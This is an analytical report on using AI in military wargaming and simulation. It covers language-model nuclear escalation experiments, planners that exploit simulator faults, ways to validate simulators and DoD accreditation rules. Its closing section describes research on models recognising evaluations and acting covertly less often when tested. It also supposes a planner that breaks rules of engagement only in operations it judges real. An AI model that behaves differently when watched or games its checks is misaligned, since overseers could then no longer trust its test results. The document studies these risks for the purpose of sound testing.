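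GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't separate the two effects. To represent accidents, his simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini chose one deliberately.

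The largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers on escalation. They included GPT-5.2, which had used tactical weapons in 64% of Payne's games. A game offers many chances to escalate, which explains some of this gap, but even a 2% chance on each turn would add up to only about 27% over 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. How dangerous a model appears can therefore depend on the design of the experiment.

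The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons also depended on the model, ranging from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. It varied with the country the model was advising as well, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a staff that consulted a model playing the enemy only once would learn little about how it usually behaves.

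Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see this sensitivity as a means of control. They had Mistral-7B, a small model, play all eight countries in a 14-day game from an earlier study. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

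The results show that users can make a model less aggressive, at least in ten runs per setting with one small model. They don't show which setting matches a real government. The settings are still useful for exploratory analysis, because a staff can test a plan against both a cautious enemy and an aggressive one. But a staff that wants its plan to succeed could also choose the setting that favors the plan.

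League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately. With 300 runs, half of them with a set goal, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 16-percentage-point difference in how often the players use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson also note that more runs of the same model can't reveal a bias that affects every run.

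### Sceptics and proponents

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play matrix games the way professionals do. In these games, players argue about what their actions would achieve. Cohen argues that people bring grudges, preferences and faulty memories to a game, and that these also shape decisions in war. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie write in War on the Rocks that wargames produce data about people, and that part of their value comes from the experience and attitudes to risk that players bring. They suspect that language models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

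League and Dawson agree that games between AI players reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. But they argue that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so a wargame without AI would leave out part of how those decisions are made. They also think it is fairer to compare AI players with human players, who have their own biases, than with an ideal player. Both sides can be right because they have different uses in mind. A language model may be a good subject for studying AI advice but a poor substitute for a Russian general.

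### What could validate a model of a foreign commander?

The Air Force hopes that personas of commanders will help it represent the fog of war and opponents such as China. Niewood, in a discussion reported by Losey, said that adversaries may think and use technology differently, and that the service is working with intelligence agencies to understand how those adversaries might use AI in war. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have the final say on a Chinese persona, but the agency would also need a referent to judge the persona against.

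History is a weak referent for a language model because the model's training data probably includes accounts of the events. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that reproduces China's decisions in its 1979 war with Vietnam may likewise be repeating what it was trained on. Such a test breaks the rule against validating a model with its training data. Validators could change the facts of the historical case and see whether the decisions change sensibly, but experts would then have to judge which changes are sensible.

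Forecasts would be a better test. Before each of the next 40 naval patrols near China, the persona could predict how Chinese forces will respond, and analysts could compare the predictions with events. The persona would have to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as predicting the same response as last time, which might usually be right. Passing would show only that the persona can predict peacetime behaviour, because a commander who only shadows a ship in peacetime might fire on it in a war.

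Validators can also check parts of the decision against intelligence, which may show how long orders take to pass between headquarters, which officers can authorise a missile launch, and what the enemy's radars can detect. A persona that reacts in two minutes to an event its headquarters would not learn of for an hour is wrong, whatever its personality.

The Air Force could test this method of building personas on American officers. In exercises, it can record what commanders believed about the enemy, what was true and what the commanders ordered. If personas built from earlier records can't predict American officers' decisions in later exercises, there is little reason to trust the method for Chinese officers, about whom the Air Force knows much less.

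If a foreign staff relied on AI advice, American validators might be able to run the same model. Four of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested came from Chinese developers. But a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. These would probably be secret, and they could change the model's answers.

Without a good referent, a claim that a persona is accurate means little. A staff could make the narrower claim that a plan works against several kinds of commander that intelligence analysts consider plausible. Analysts could dispute or add to the list, but nobody could show that it included the real commander. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends using language-model experiments to generate hypotheses and warns that they can't replace history, human experiments or expert surveys.

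### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament sets an AI planner developed by Strategy Robot against opponents the company doesn't control. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply, and participants play online in Command Professional Edition. According to the announcement quoted by Harper, the AI uses "computational game-theory techniques" to generate plans and adapt them during play, rather than following a script. The tournament was due to begin on 1 December 2026 and last four months, and no results appear to be public yet.

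A convincing win would be better evidence of skill than a high score in self-play. If the AI won 70 of 100 games, its true win rate against similar players would probably be between about 60% and 80%. The win rate would also depend on whether the scenario favoured one side. Marine Corps University, which hosts Mindgame, avoids this problem in another tournament by having each pair of players play two games at once, one from each side, a format that would also suit Mindgame.

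The players might also find weaknesses in the AI. They will have a language-model tool for reviewing their games, and a trick that works could spread among them before the tournament ends. If several players began to win in the same way, that would be evidence that the AI is exploitable. If no such pattern appeared, that would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because a program trained to beat the AI might find a weakness that people had missed.

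A win by the AI would leave several questions about war open. The players are volunteers competing for prizes, not enemy commanders who have staffs and intelligence and answer to governments. Nobody has fought a large battle between drone swarms and carrier strike groups, so the scenarios have no direct referent. The AI could also win because of a fault in Command. Experienced players would be well placed to notice this, particularly if the organisers asked them to report any tactic that seemed impossible.

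These gaps matter less for the Marines' immediate aim of giving people a skilled opponent. But the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has also used Command since January 2020 in studies of what forces the service should have, according to the Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021). It might therefore be worth checking whether any fault the AI uncovers in the tournament also affected those studies.

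## Methods for making simulators harder to exploit

If players in the Mindgame tournament expose a fault in Command, its developers can repair it. But a planner may also rely on faults that no player has noticed, so developers need methods that limit the damage from undiscovered errors, as well as ways to find and correct them. Most of the evidence for such methods comes from robots and fighter aircraft, because engineers can test those in a simulator and soon afterwards in the real world.

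### Randomising uncertain parameters

If a developer sets the range of an enemy missile at exactly 100 kilometres, a planner may learn to keep its aircraft circling at 101 kilometres, like the Red aircraft that waited at the edge of Blue's defences in the British RET simulator. With randomisation, the simulator draws a new range between 80 and 120 kilometres before each training battle. An aircraft at 101 kilometres is then within range in almost half the battles, so the planner learns to stay farther back. Exploratory analysis varies assumptions in a similar way, but to judge an existing plan rather than to train a planner.

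Developers can also randomise the information an agent receives. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the Air Force test pilot Search (2025) lists some common faults of real sensors. Radar warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky, and the position error of an aircraft without GPS may grow by 0.8 nautical miles or more every hour. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials could depend on exact coordinates, but an agent trained with such faults would have less reason to do so.

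The best military evidence for randomisation comes from the Have Remy flights of 2025, in which agents trained this way flew a real fighter. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real world would fall somewhere within the range of conditions the agents had met in training. If the real missile reaches 140 kilometres, it falls outside the interval used in training. A developer could widen the interval, but a planner that has to allow for a range of 200 kilometres may keep its aircraft too far away to achieve anything. No interval helps with features the simulator leaves out, such as launchers that move.

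Randomisation also treats a fixed but unknown quantity as if it varied at random. Suppose a plan earns 100 points when the missile's range is below 118 kilometres and nothing when it is longer. If 95% of the ranges drawn in training are below 118 kilometres, the plan averages 95 points and beats one that always earns 90. But the real missile has only one range, and if that is 119 kilometres, the first plan will fail every time a commander uses it.

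### Penalising uncertain plans

Another method lowers a plan's score when the simulator's result for it is doubtful:

adjusted score = simulated score − λ × estimated error

The staff chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to uncertainty. One way to estimate the error is to run each plan in several models and take the standard deviation of the results. In the example below, a staff runs two air-campaign plans in four models and records the percentage of assigned targets destroyed.

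| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Standard deviation | Adjusted score (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a valley | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Over the sea | 72 | 72 | 72 | 80 | 74 | 4 | 72 |

The penalty ranks the sea route above the valley, which the staff would otherwise choose. Perhaps the fourth model has finer terrain data, in which the hills don't hide the aircraft from radar. The penalty works even if the staff don't know this, although it would be worth finding out.

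The choice depends on λ. The valley still wins at any value below 0.375, and the right value can't be determined from the four models. A team with live data could set λ by comparing estimated errors with real ones, but a campaign staff would mostly have to guess. A high λ also keeps the planner close to what people have already modelled well, so it rejects discoveries along with exploits.

If there are some data from the real system, a program can learn to recognise simulated events that don't resemble them and reduce the reward for those events. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs of this kind, DARC and PAR, among other methods, on simulated walking robots, with a detailed simulator standing in for reality and a simplified one serving as the simulator. DARC did very well on a four-legged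 robot, for which training in the simplified simulator alone already worked. On a humanoid robot, for which it didn't, DARC did no better than training only on the scarce data from the detailed simulator, and sometimes did worse. PAR was more dependable, beating that baseline in 14 of 16 settings and never doing clearly worse. Neither method could help much with a future war, because there are no data from it to compare with the simulator.

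The penalty's main weakness is that models can share an error. If all four models use the same wrong terrain map, they will give similar results and the estimated error will be small. A planner that searches widely also tends to find the plans whose error the staff has underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse. If one plan in 100,000 is an exploit and the penalty catches 99% of exploits, a planner that tries a million random plans will find about ten exploits, with roughly a 10% chance that at least one gets past the penalty. With ten million plans, the chance is 63%.

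### Mixing cheap and detailed models

A planner needs many battles, and a detailed simulator may be too slow to run them. A planner that trains only in a fast, simplified simulator will learn to exploit the simplifications. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this by using the fast simulator to correct for luck in the detailed simulator's results.

For example, an analyst can afford only ten battles in the detailed simulator, and they cost Blue 9 aircraft on average. The analyst repeats the same ten battles in the cheap simulator, with the same starting positions and the same random draws, and gets an average of 7. Over 10,000 other battles, the cheap simulator averages 6. The ten battles were therefore unluckier than usual, by about one aircraft, and the analyst subtracts part of that from the detailed result:

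corrected estimate = 9 − 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 8.2

The simpler simulator seems to understate losses by about two aircraft, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between that simulator's two averages. The factor of 0.8 depends on the correlation ρ between the two simulators' results, and the best factor leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variance. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, which is as good as running the detailed simulator about five times as often. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%, so the simpler simulator is hardly worth running.

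Statisticians call this a control variate. Liu and colleagues apply it to the calculation that determines how a reinforcement learning program changes its policy. On their hardest task, a humanoid walking over rough ground, the method with the smallest amounts of detailed data matched ordinary training with 16 times as much. An earlier version, *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025), gave its most consistent gains when the two simulators differed only mildly or moderately.

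The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube. They started with a policy that succeeded almost every time in simulation and 40% of the time on the real arm. In the simulator, the policy always received the cube's exact position, while the real arm's camera lost sight of the cube for much of the task. After 320 more attempts on the real arm, a policy that learned from those attempts alone succeeded in 55% of tests, and one that also used the simulator for correction succeeded in 91.7%. Each method had only three training runs, but the worst run with the simulator (90%) beat the best run without it (70%).

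As the mixed policy improved on the real arm, its success rate in the simulator fell, as one would expect if it was losing behaviors that worked only in simulation. Anyone judging it by its simulated score would have thought it was getting worse.

When the method is used with two simulators instead of a simulator and a robot, it makes better use of the detailed simulator but can't make it more accurate, so a planner can still exploit any fault in it. Liu and colleagues also accept a small possible bias in their calculation to keep the two sets of results closely correlated.

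#### DARPA's AIR programme

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) develops AI agents for air combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side. Half of the programme is about the simulations. DARPA's *AIR* page calls for fast and accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve automatically as they receive more data. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reports that the agency planned to award $70 million over four years. By July 2026 it had invested more than $132 million in AIR, according to budget documents cited by Aerospace America.

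Lockheed Martin won one of the contracts, for surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons (*Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract*). A surrogate model is a fast approximation trained to reproduce a slower model's results. It might take a thousandth of a second to calculate a radar detection that takes the detailed model a minute. The surrogate copies the slow model's errors and adds its own where it had few training examples. An AI planner is likely to end up in those conditions, because engineers would mostly have chosen ordinary examples. A surrogate that estimates its uncertainty, as DARPA wants, could supply the error term for a penalty. DARPA's public description doesn't include a method for checking those estimates.

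### Testing the plan in another simulator

A staff can also test the winning plan in a simulator that a different team built and that the planner has never trained in. If the plan succeeds in 91% of battles in the first simulator and 30% in the second, at least one simulator is wrong. The success rates don't show which, but the staff can look for the error by comparing how the plan plays out in each.

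In the walking-robot experiments, small differences between simulators were enough to make some policies fail. Liu and colleagues simplified their detailed simulator by using cruder collision shapes, longer time steps and less exact physics calculations, and by letting the robot's limbs pass through each other. Policies trained only in the simplified version worked well on the four-legged robot, but for the humanoid on rough ground, three of the six training runs produced policies that transferred poorly. Two military simulators from different companies would probably differ much more than these two versions did.

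A plan may fail in the second simulator even if it did not exploit a flaw in the first. It may depend on a command that the second simulator carries out differently, or the two simulators' controls may not match. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) identifies moving agents from the programs where they learn to military simulation systems as a separate challenge, and recommends work on common standards.

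A plan's success in a second simulator can also mislead if the two simulators share data. For example, 60 of 100 exploits might depend on programming mistakes and the other 40 on wrong figures in an intelligence report that both teams used. If the second team had a 5% chance of repeating each programming mistake, its simulator would on average expose 57 of the first 60 exploits and none of the other 40. The American services' simulators are likely to share such figures because the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on intelligence about foreign weapons. Comparing simulators that share the agency's figures can't reveal errors in those figures. An ally's simulator, based on the ally's own intelligence, would be a better check if the ally were willing to share its results.

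A second simulator, used to check plans developed in the first, loses its value if the staff uses it too often. If the planner keeps submitting plans until one passes in both simulators, it has in effect trained in both, and the plan that passes may exploit flaws in both. The staff should save the second simulator for a few finished plans and withhold its scores from the planner.

### Learning agents as fault finders

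A program that searches for high scores is good at finding a simulator's errors, so developers can use one to test the simulator before anyone relies on it. They train several agents with different rewards, examine the best and strangest results, and ask an expert whether real units could have done the same. If not, they fix the fault and repeat the process. The Army Research Laboratory's agents exposed such a fault by accident when they drove armour across impassable ground.

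Each repair changes the software, so the team has to repeat the affected checks. After correcting the terrain, the team may only need to compare it with a map again. But if the team changes how fast armoured units move everywhere, it may need new live data and a new accreditation.

The hardest part of reviewing simulated battles is choosing which ones to examine. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained programs to predict the winners of simulated battles between two pairs of AIR agents. Their best program was right 91.7% of the time, and another was right 87.8% of the time a minute into the battle. They also tried to predict tactical errors and unusual game plans. Such a program learns from the simulator's results, so it can't be used to judge whether they are realistic, but the battles it gets wrong are good ones to review. For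 the Army laboratory's 212,000 training battles, the same accuracy would leave about 17,600 to watch. At ten minutes each, one officer would need nearly a year and a half to watch them, compared with 17 years for the full set.

Developers also need to know how many faults remain. Software inspectors sometimes estimate this with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one group of agents finds 20 faults, a second group finds 15, and 10 of those were found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and two groups of similar agents will tend to find the same easy ones.

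#### The Airbus and Bundeswehr study

Airbus and the German armed forces have used learning agents to look for weaknesses in operational plans. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2025) describes the work, which uses a battalion-level simulator called ReLeGSim. An officer draws attack routes and objectives on a map. A trained agent carries out the plan against an opponent that sticks strictly to its own, and decides details such as when to call for artillery fire. The system repeats the battle under many starting conditions, measures success, losses and time, and draws heatmaps of where units went and fought.

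The agent first learned to fight without a plan. Training went through 14 levels, from one attacker with no opponents to seven units on each side, and took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors. The team then tried to get the agent to follow a plan by rewarding it for staying near its assigned route, but this didn't work, even after the reward function had grown to more than 200 lines of code. The team finally used action masking, which blocks every action that doesn't fit the plan.

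Masking can also prevent some exploits. An agent may accept a penalty for moving onto impassable ground in exchange for a larger reward, but it cannot make the move if a mask removes that option. Whoever designs the mask must know that the ground is impassable. Masks can also make a test less realistic. A real company commander under heavy fire might leave the planned route, and Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that masking can rule out such useful deviations.

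Möbius and colleagues call their method plan validation, but it tests the plan, not the simulator. They stress the need to verify and validate such AI systems but report no comparison of ReLeGSim with live data. One stage of their method could even carry an exploit into a plan. In that stage, officers get ideas for new plans from heatmaps of the routes that the untethered agent prefers. ReLeGSim builds its terrain from real elevation data and satellite images. If these wrongly show a marsh as firm ground, the agent may favour a route through the marsh, and an officer may then build a plan around that route. Checking the favoured routes on the heatmap against a survey of the ground could expose the error.

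### Feeding live results back

The most direct way to remove a fidelity gap is to test the simulated behaviour in the real world, correct the simulator or the agent, and repeat. The best public evidence comes from three series of flights on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI agents. A pilot stays on board to take over if something goes wrong.

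| Flights | Date | Number | Opponent | Source of the agent's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution | December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | Simulated aircraft, then a crewed F-16 | Exact data about the opponent |
| Have Remy | Autumn 2025 | About 6 | Simulated missiles | Data from the simulation |
| HAVE HEAT | April 2026 | 8 | A crewed T-38 jet | A real infrared sensor |

#### Air Combat Evolution

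DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began in 2019 and included the AlphaDogfight Trials. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, sharing a series of 12 flights with a second programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". By September 2023 the ACE agents were flying against a crewed F-16, including nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other (TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*).

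The agents could control a real fighter and carry out attacking and defensive manoeuvres without breaking any of the safety rules for training, but their judgement of distance and speed transferred less well from the simulator. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, recalls in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the agent flew more precisely and safely on later flights. Shield AI doesn't report whether anyone also found the cause in the simulator. If nobody did, the next agent trained there could learn the same habit.

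Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the work, lists changes to the agents, the control laws, the test points and the onboard software. The flights are therefore good evidence that engineers can move an agent from simulator to aircraft if they keep correcting it, but much weaker evidence that an agent would transfer without corrections. There is no public figure for how often the agents won.

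The X-62A removed only some of the differences between simulation and war. Search points out that the agent received its opponent's position and movements directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors might produce megabits of data every second. The ACE flights tested the simulator's physics but still gave the agent unrealistic information. By Search's account, the programme also took years, tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts.

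#### Have Remy

In Have Remy, a narrower project, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents that dodge missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the company's software completed billions of simulated missions in hours. The team trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best ones to increasingly detailed simulators. At least five agents reached the aircraft and flew more than 100 test points.

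The aircraft mostly did what the simulations had led the students to expect, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some manoeuvres were unfamiliar. Wang recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, so that the crew floated out of their seats. Human pilots would seldom turn this way because it is very uncomfortable, but the agent could not feel discomfort.

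The flight showed that a real F-16 can make that turn, but not whether the turn would defeat a real missile, because the missile existed only in software. If the simulated missile responds too slowly to a downward turn, the agent may have learned an exploit that more flights against the same simulated missile wouldn't reveal. The participants concluded that the agents had successfully transferred from simulation to flight, but noted that they weren't measuring how many missiles the agents avoided.

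Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate the aircraft's behaviour in simulation and send corrected software back within hours. This speed helps validation because the team can soon check each correction against a new flight.

#### Real sensors

Flights in 2026 began to close the information gap. In HAVE HEAT, agents used an infrared sensor to find a live T-38 and steer the X-62A into position against it. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights (The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026)). The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, but even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 90%.

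In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent in its AIR programme was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that gives AI control of the aircraft and its sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. James Valpiani, who then managed the programme, told Aerospace America that the agents would have to make decisions with the same limited knowledge as human pilots. The agents will start with dogfights, move on to single opponents at longer distances, and finish with four-against-four battles, all with simulated weapons.

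### Why a campaign offers no such loop

Air combat suits this cycle because a fight lasts minutes, instruments record almost everything, a safety pilot can take over from a bad agent, and the crew can reset and try again on the same flight. Have Remy collected over 100 results from about six flights. A hundred repetitions of a ten-day campaign would take almost three years of continuous fighting, and each would need thousands of people and an opponent who behaved like the real enemy. A real war can't be used for this cycle either, because nobody can stop it to correct the planner and start again from the first day.

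An air force can use exercises to measure parts of a campaign, such as how many sorties each aircraft flies a day, how long engineers take to repair a runway, and how long orders take to arrive. If the simulator allows each aircraft three sorties a day but real squadrons manage two, the developer can correct the figure so that an AI planner can no longer exploit the extra flights. This correction won't make the simulator any better at predicting when an enemy commander will retreat.

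DARPA wants to update models during operations. In the request for proposals for its DISCORD programme, reposted by FedOps, it seeks advances in "online dynamics learning", which means adjusting a model while data are still arriving. Another 2026 programme, Cypher Forge, aims to build models that learn in real time and to safely maximise what they learn (DARPA (2026)). Engineers choose which data to collect in a flight test, but in a war the enemy partly determines what data are available. If the enemy holds back its longest-range missiles for three days, a model that updates every night will gradually lower its estimate of their range, and on the fourth day the planner may send aircraft within reach of them.

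## Can a simulator be accredited for training or testing an AI strategist?

An AI campaign planner can't learn from repeated live trials as the X-62A's agents did, so anyone deciding whether to trust one would have to rely largely on simulation. The Defense Department has one set of rules for accrediting the simulator and another for testing the AI. Both were written for other cases, and together they don't fully cover an AI strategist.

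### Which rules apply

DoD Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense's general rule on simulations, does not mention AI, but it covers any simulation that supports the department's processes, products or decisions. A simulator that trains a planner for the Air Force supports a product, and one that tests the planner supports a decision, so both need accreditation. It is less clear whether the instruction applies if a company trained its planner in its own simulator before it had a government customer. The instruction covers simulations that defence organisations develop, use or manage, or that others handle on their behalf, and the company could argue that its simulator was none of these.

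The instruction also encourages officials to consider a simulator's "maturity", including its history of use. Twenty years of use by analysts is reasonable evidence that a simulator will suit another analyst, but weaker evidence that it will suit an AI planner, which will try many plans that no analyst ever ran.

The Department of Defense's stricter rules for official tests are in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). They would cover a simulator used in place of live data in the final test of an AI planner the department was buying, but not a separate simulator used only to train the planner. The manual mentions AI only as a tool that may help with VV&A.

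The rules for testing the AI itself are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued on the same day. Its definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, which would seem to cover a planner, but the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Omega, IFPV and the Army's OpSim agent all use one of the two named methods. The manual relies on measures such as accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. These suit a program that looks for tanks in photographs, but campaign plans have no set of correct answers to score against.

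A third set of rules, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), governs weapons that can select or engage targets with some independence. It excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a planner that writes a plan for a commander to read. But its "semi-autonomous" weapons include those that use autonomy to prioritise targets or decide when to fire, so a planner connected directly to missile launchers might count as part of such a weapon. Testers would then have to show that it works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, which they couldn't do with a scripted enemy.

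These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Neither the updated directive nor the test methods appeared to be public by early December, although parts of the methods may be classified.

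Commentators disagree about what the new directive should do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring many AI planners under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing framework. The new directive could also loosen the rules. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department's decision in January to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that it would reassess earlier restraints.

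The Department of Defense also offers guidance on developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a guidebook for autonomous systems (2025) in September. The second lists Directive 3000.09 and Instruction 5000.61 among the policies that apply, so testers of autonomous systems are expected to know the simulation rules. But a guidebook can't fill the gap in the manual on operational testing, which excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

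### The planner decides what needs validating

If the department applied both manuals to an AI planner anyway, the AI manual would require any simulation used in the test to be accredited under the simulation rules. Under those rules, validators must finish their work in the relevant region of the operational envelope before anyone accredits the simulator. Engineers can identify that region from the test plan for a missile test, but for an AI planner it depends on which plans the planner will choose, and nobody knows that until the planner has been trained.

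A team might validate the air-campaign simulator for the routes and altitudes in the staff's past plans, then train the planner and find that 70% of its best plans cross the coast at a height of 50 metres, where nobody has flown a test. The team flies the tests, corrects the simulator and retrains the planner, which may now prefer a different untested route. Each round removes an error, but no one can predict how many rounds there will be.

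The team needs a rule for stopping, which could be that no more than 1% of the planner's simulated campaigns leave the tested conditions. By the limit given earlier, the planner's score in a simulator that was perfect within those conditions could then be wrong by at most 1% of the maximum. A method that takes less work is to block every action outside the tested conditions, as the Airbus team blocked actions that didn't fit its plans. This makes the validation report relevant again, but it also prevents the planner from using any good idea that lies outside those conditions.

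The result applies only to the planner that the team examined. A retrained version, or one built on a newer language model, may choose different plans and so depend on different parts of the simulator. The accreditation record should therefore list the versions of both the planner and the simulator. Repeating the assessment for each new version would be hard to reconcile with the department's aim of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release, since a single round of test flights could take longer.

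Under the Department of Defense's simulation manual, the group that manages VV&A is part of the wider test team, and the AI manual requires that team to include AI experts. Those experts could log the conditions that the planner seeks out and give the list to the validators, though neither manual requires them to.

### Training and testing in one simulator

The Department of Defense's AI manual has sensible rules to stop developers from teaching to the test. Developers train a system on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, the independent test set, which has nothing in common with the others and which the developers never see. (The manual calls the second set the "validation dataset", which is unfortunate, because in the simulation rules data used for tuning is exactly what a team can't use for validation.)

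The obvious independent test set for an AI planner is a collection of unfamiliar scenarios. The manual suggests using existing defence planning scenarios and adding conditions unlike those in training. This would expose a planner that had memorised a few battles, but not one that had learned to exploit faulty rules in the simulator, because the new scenarios would run under the same rules.

Suppose planner A would succeed in 60% of real operations and scores 65% in the simulator. Planner B would succeed in 50% but scores 80%, because it exploits places where a fault in the simulated terrain hides its aircraft. Testers run both on 1,000 unseen scenarios, confirm B's score to within about 2.5 percentage points, and choose B, the worse planner. Running more scenarios would make them more confident in that choice without correcting for the terrain fault.

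The test therefore has to use rules that the planner hasn't trained on, as well as scenarios it hasn't seen. It might use another team's simulator, human opponents, or live exercises that cover parts of the plan. The AI manual mentions "differential testing", in which testers compare similar programs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault, and a team could apply this to two simulators. But neither manual forbids training and testing a planner in the same accredited simulator. Under the AI manual, developers and testers are even expected to use a combined live, virtual and constructive environment throughout a system's life. Sharing an environment does little harm when an image classifier is tested on withheld photographs, but it could defeat the purpose of withholding scenarios from a planner.

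### A planner that recognises a test

A simulator could model every radar and terrain feature accurately and still give a misleading test if the planner behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and have measured it in language models.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a group of humans. Both the model and the humans did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent carrying out a task rather than ordinary conversation, which is a bad sign for testing planners.

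There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Extra training cut the frequency of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In a different experiment, described in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

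By early 2026, models' tendency to recognize tests was interfering with testing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of the model. Its output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments.

None of these models was planning a military campaign, and newer models may behave differently, but the risk is still worth taking seriously. Suppose a planner violates its rules of engagement in 10% of the operations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, it will violate the rules in only 1% of test runs, and testers will have a 37% chance of seeing no violations in 100 runs. Misclassifying a real war as a wargame would be just as serious, because the planner might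 accept losses that it would otherwise have avoided.

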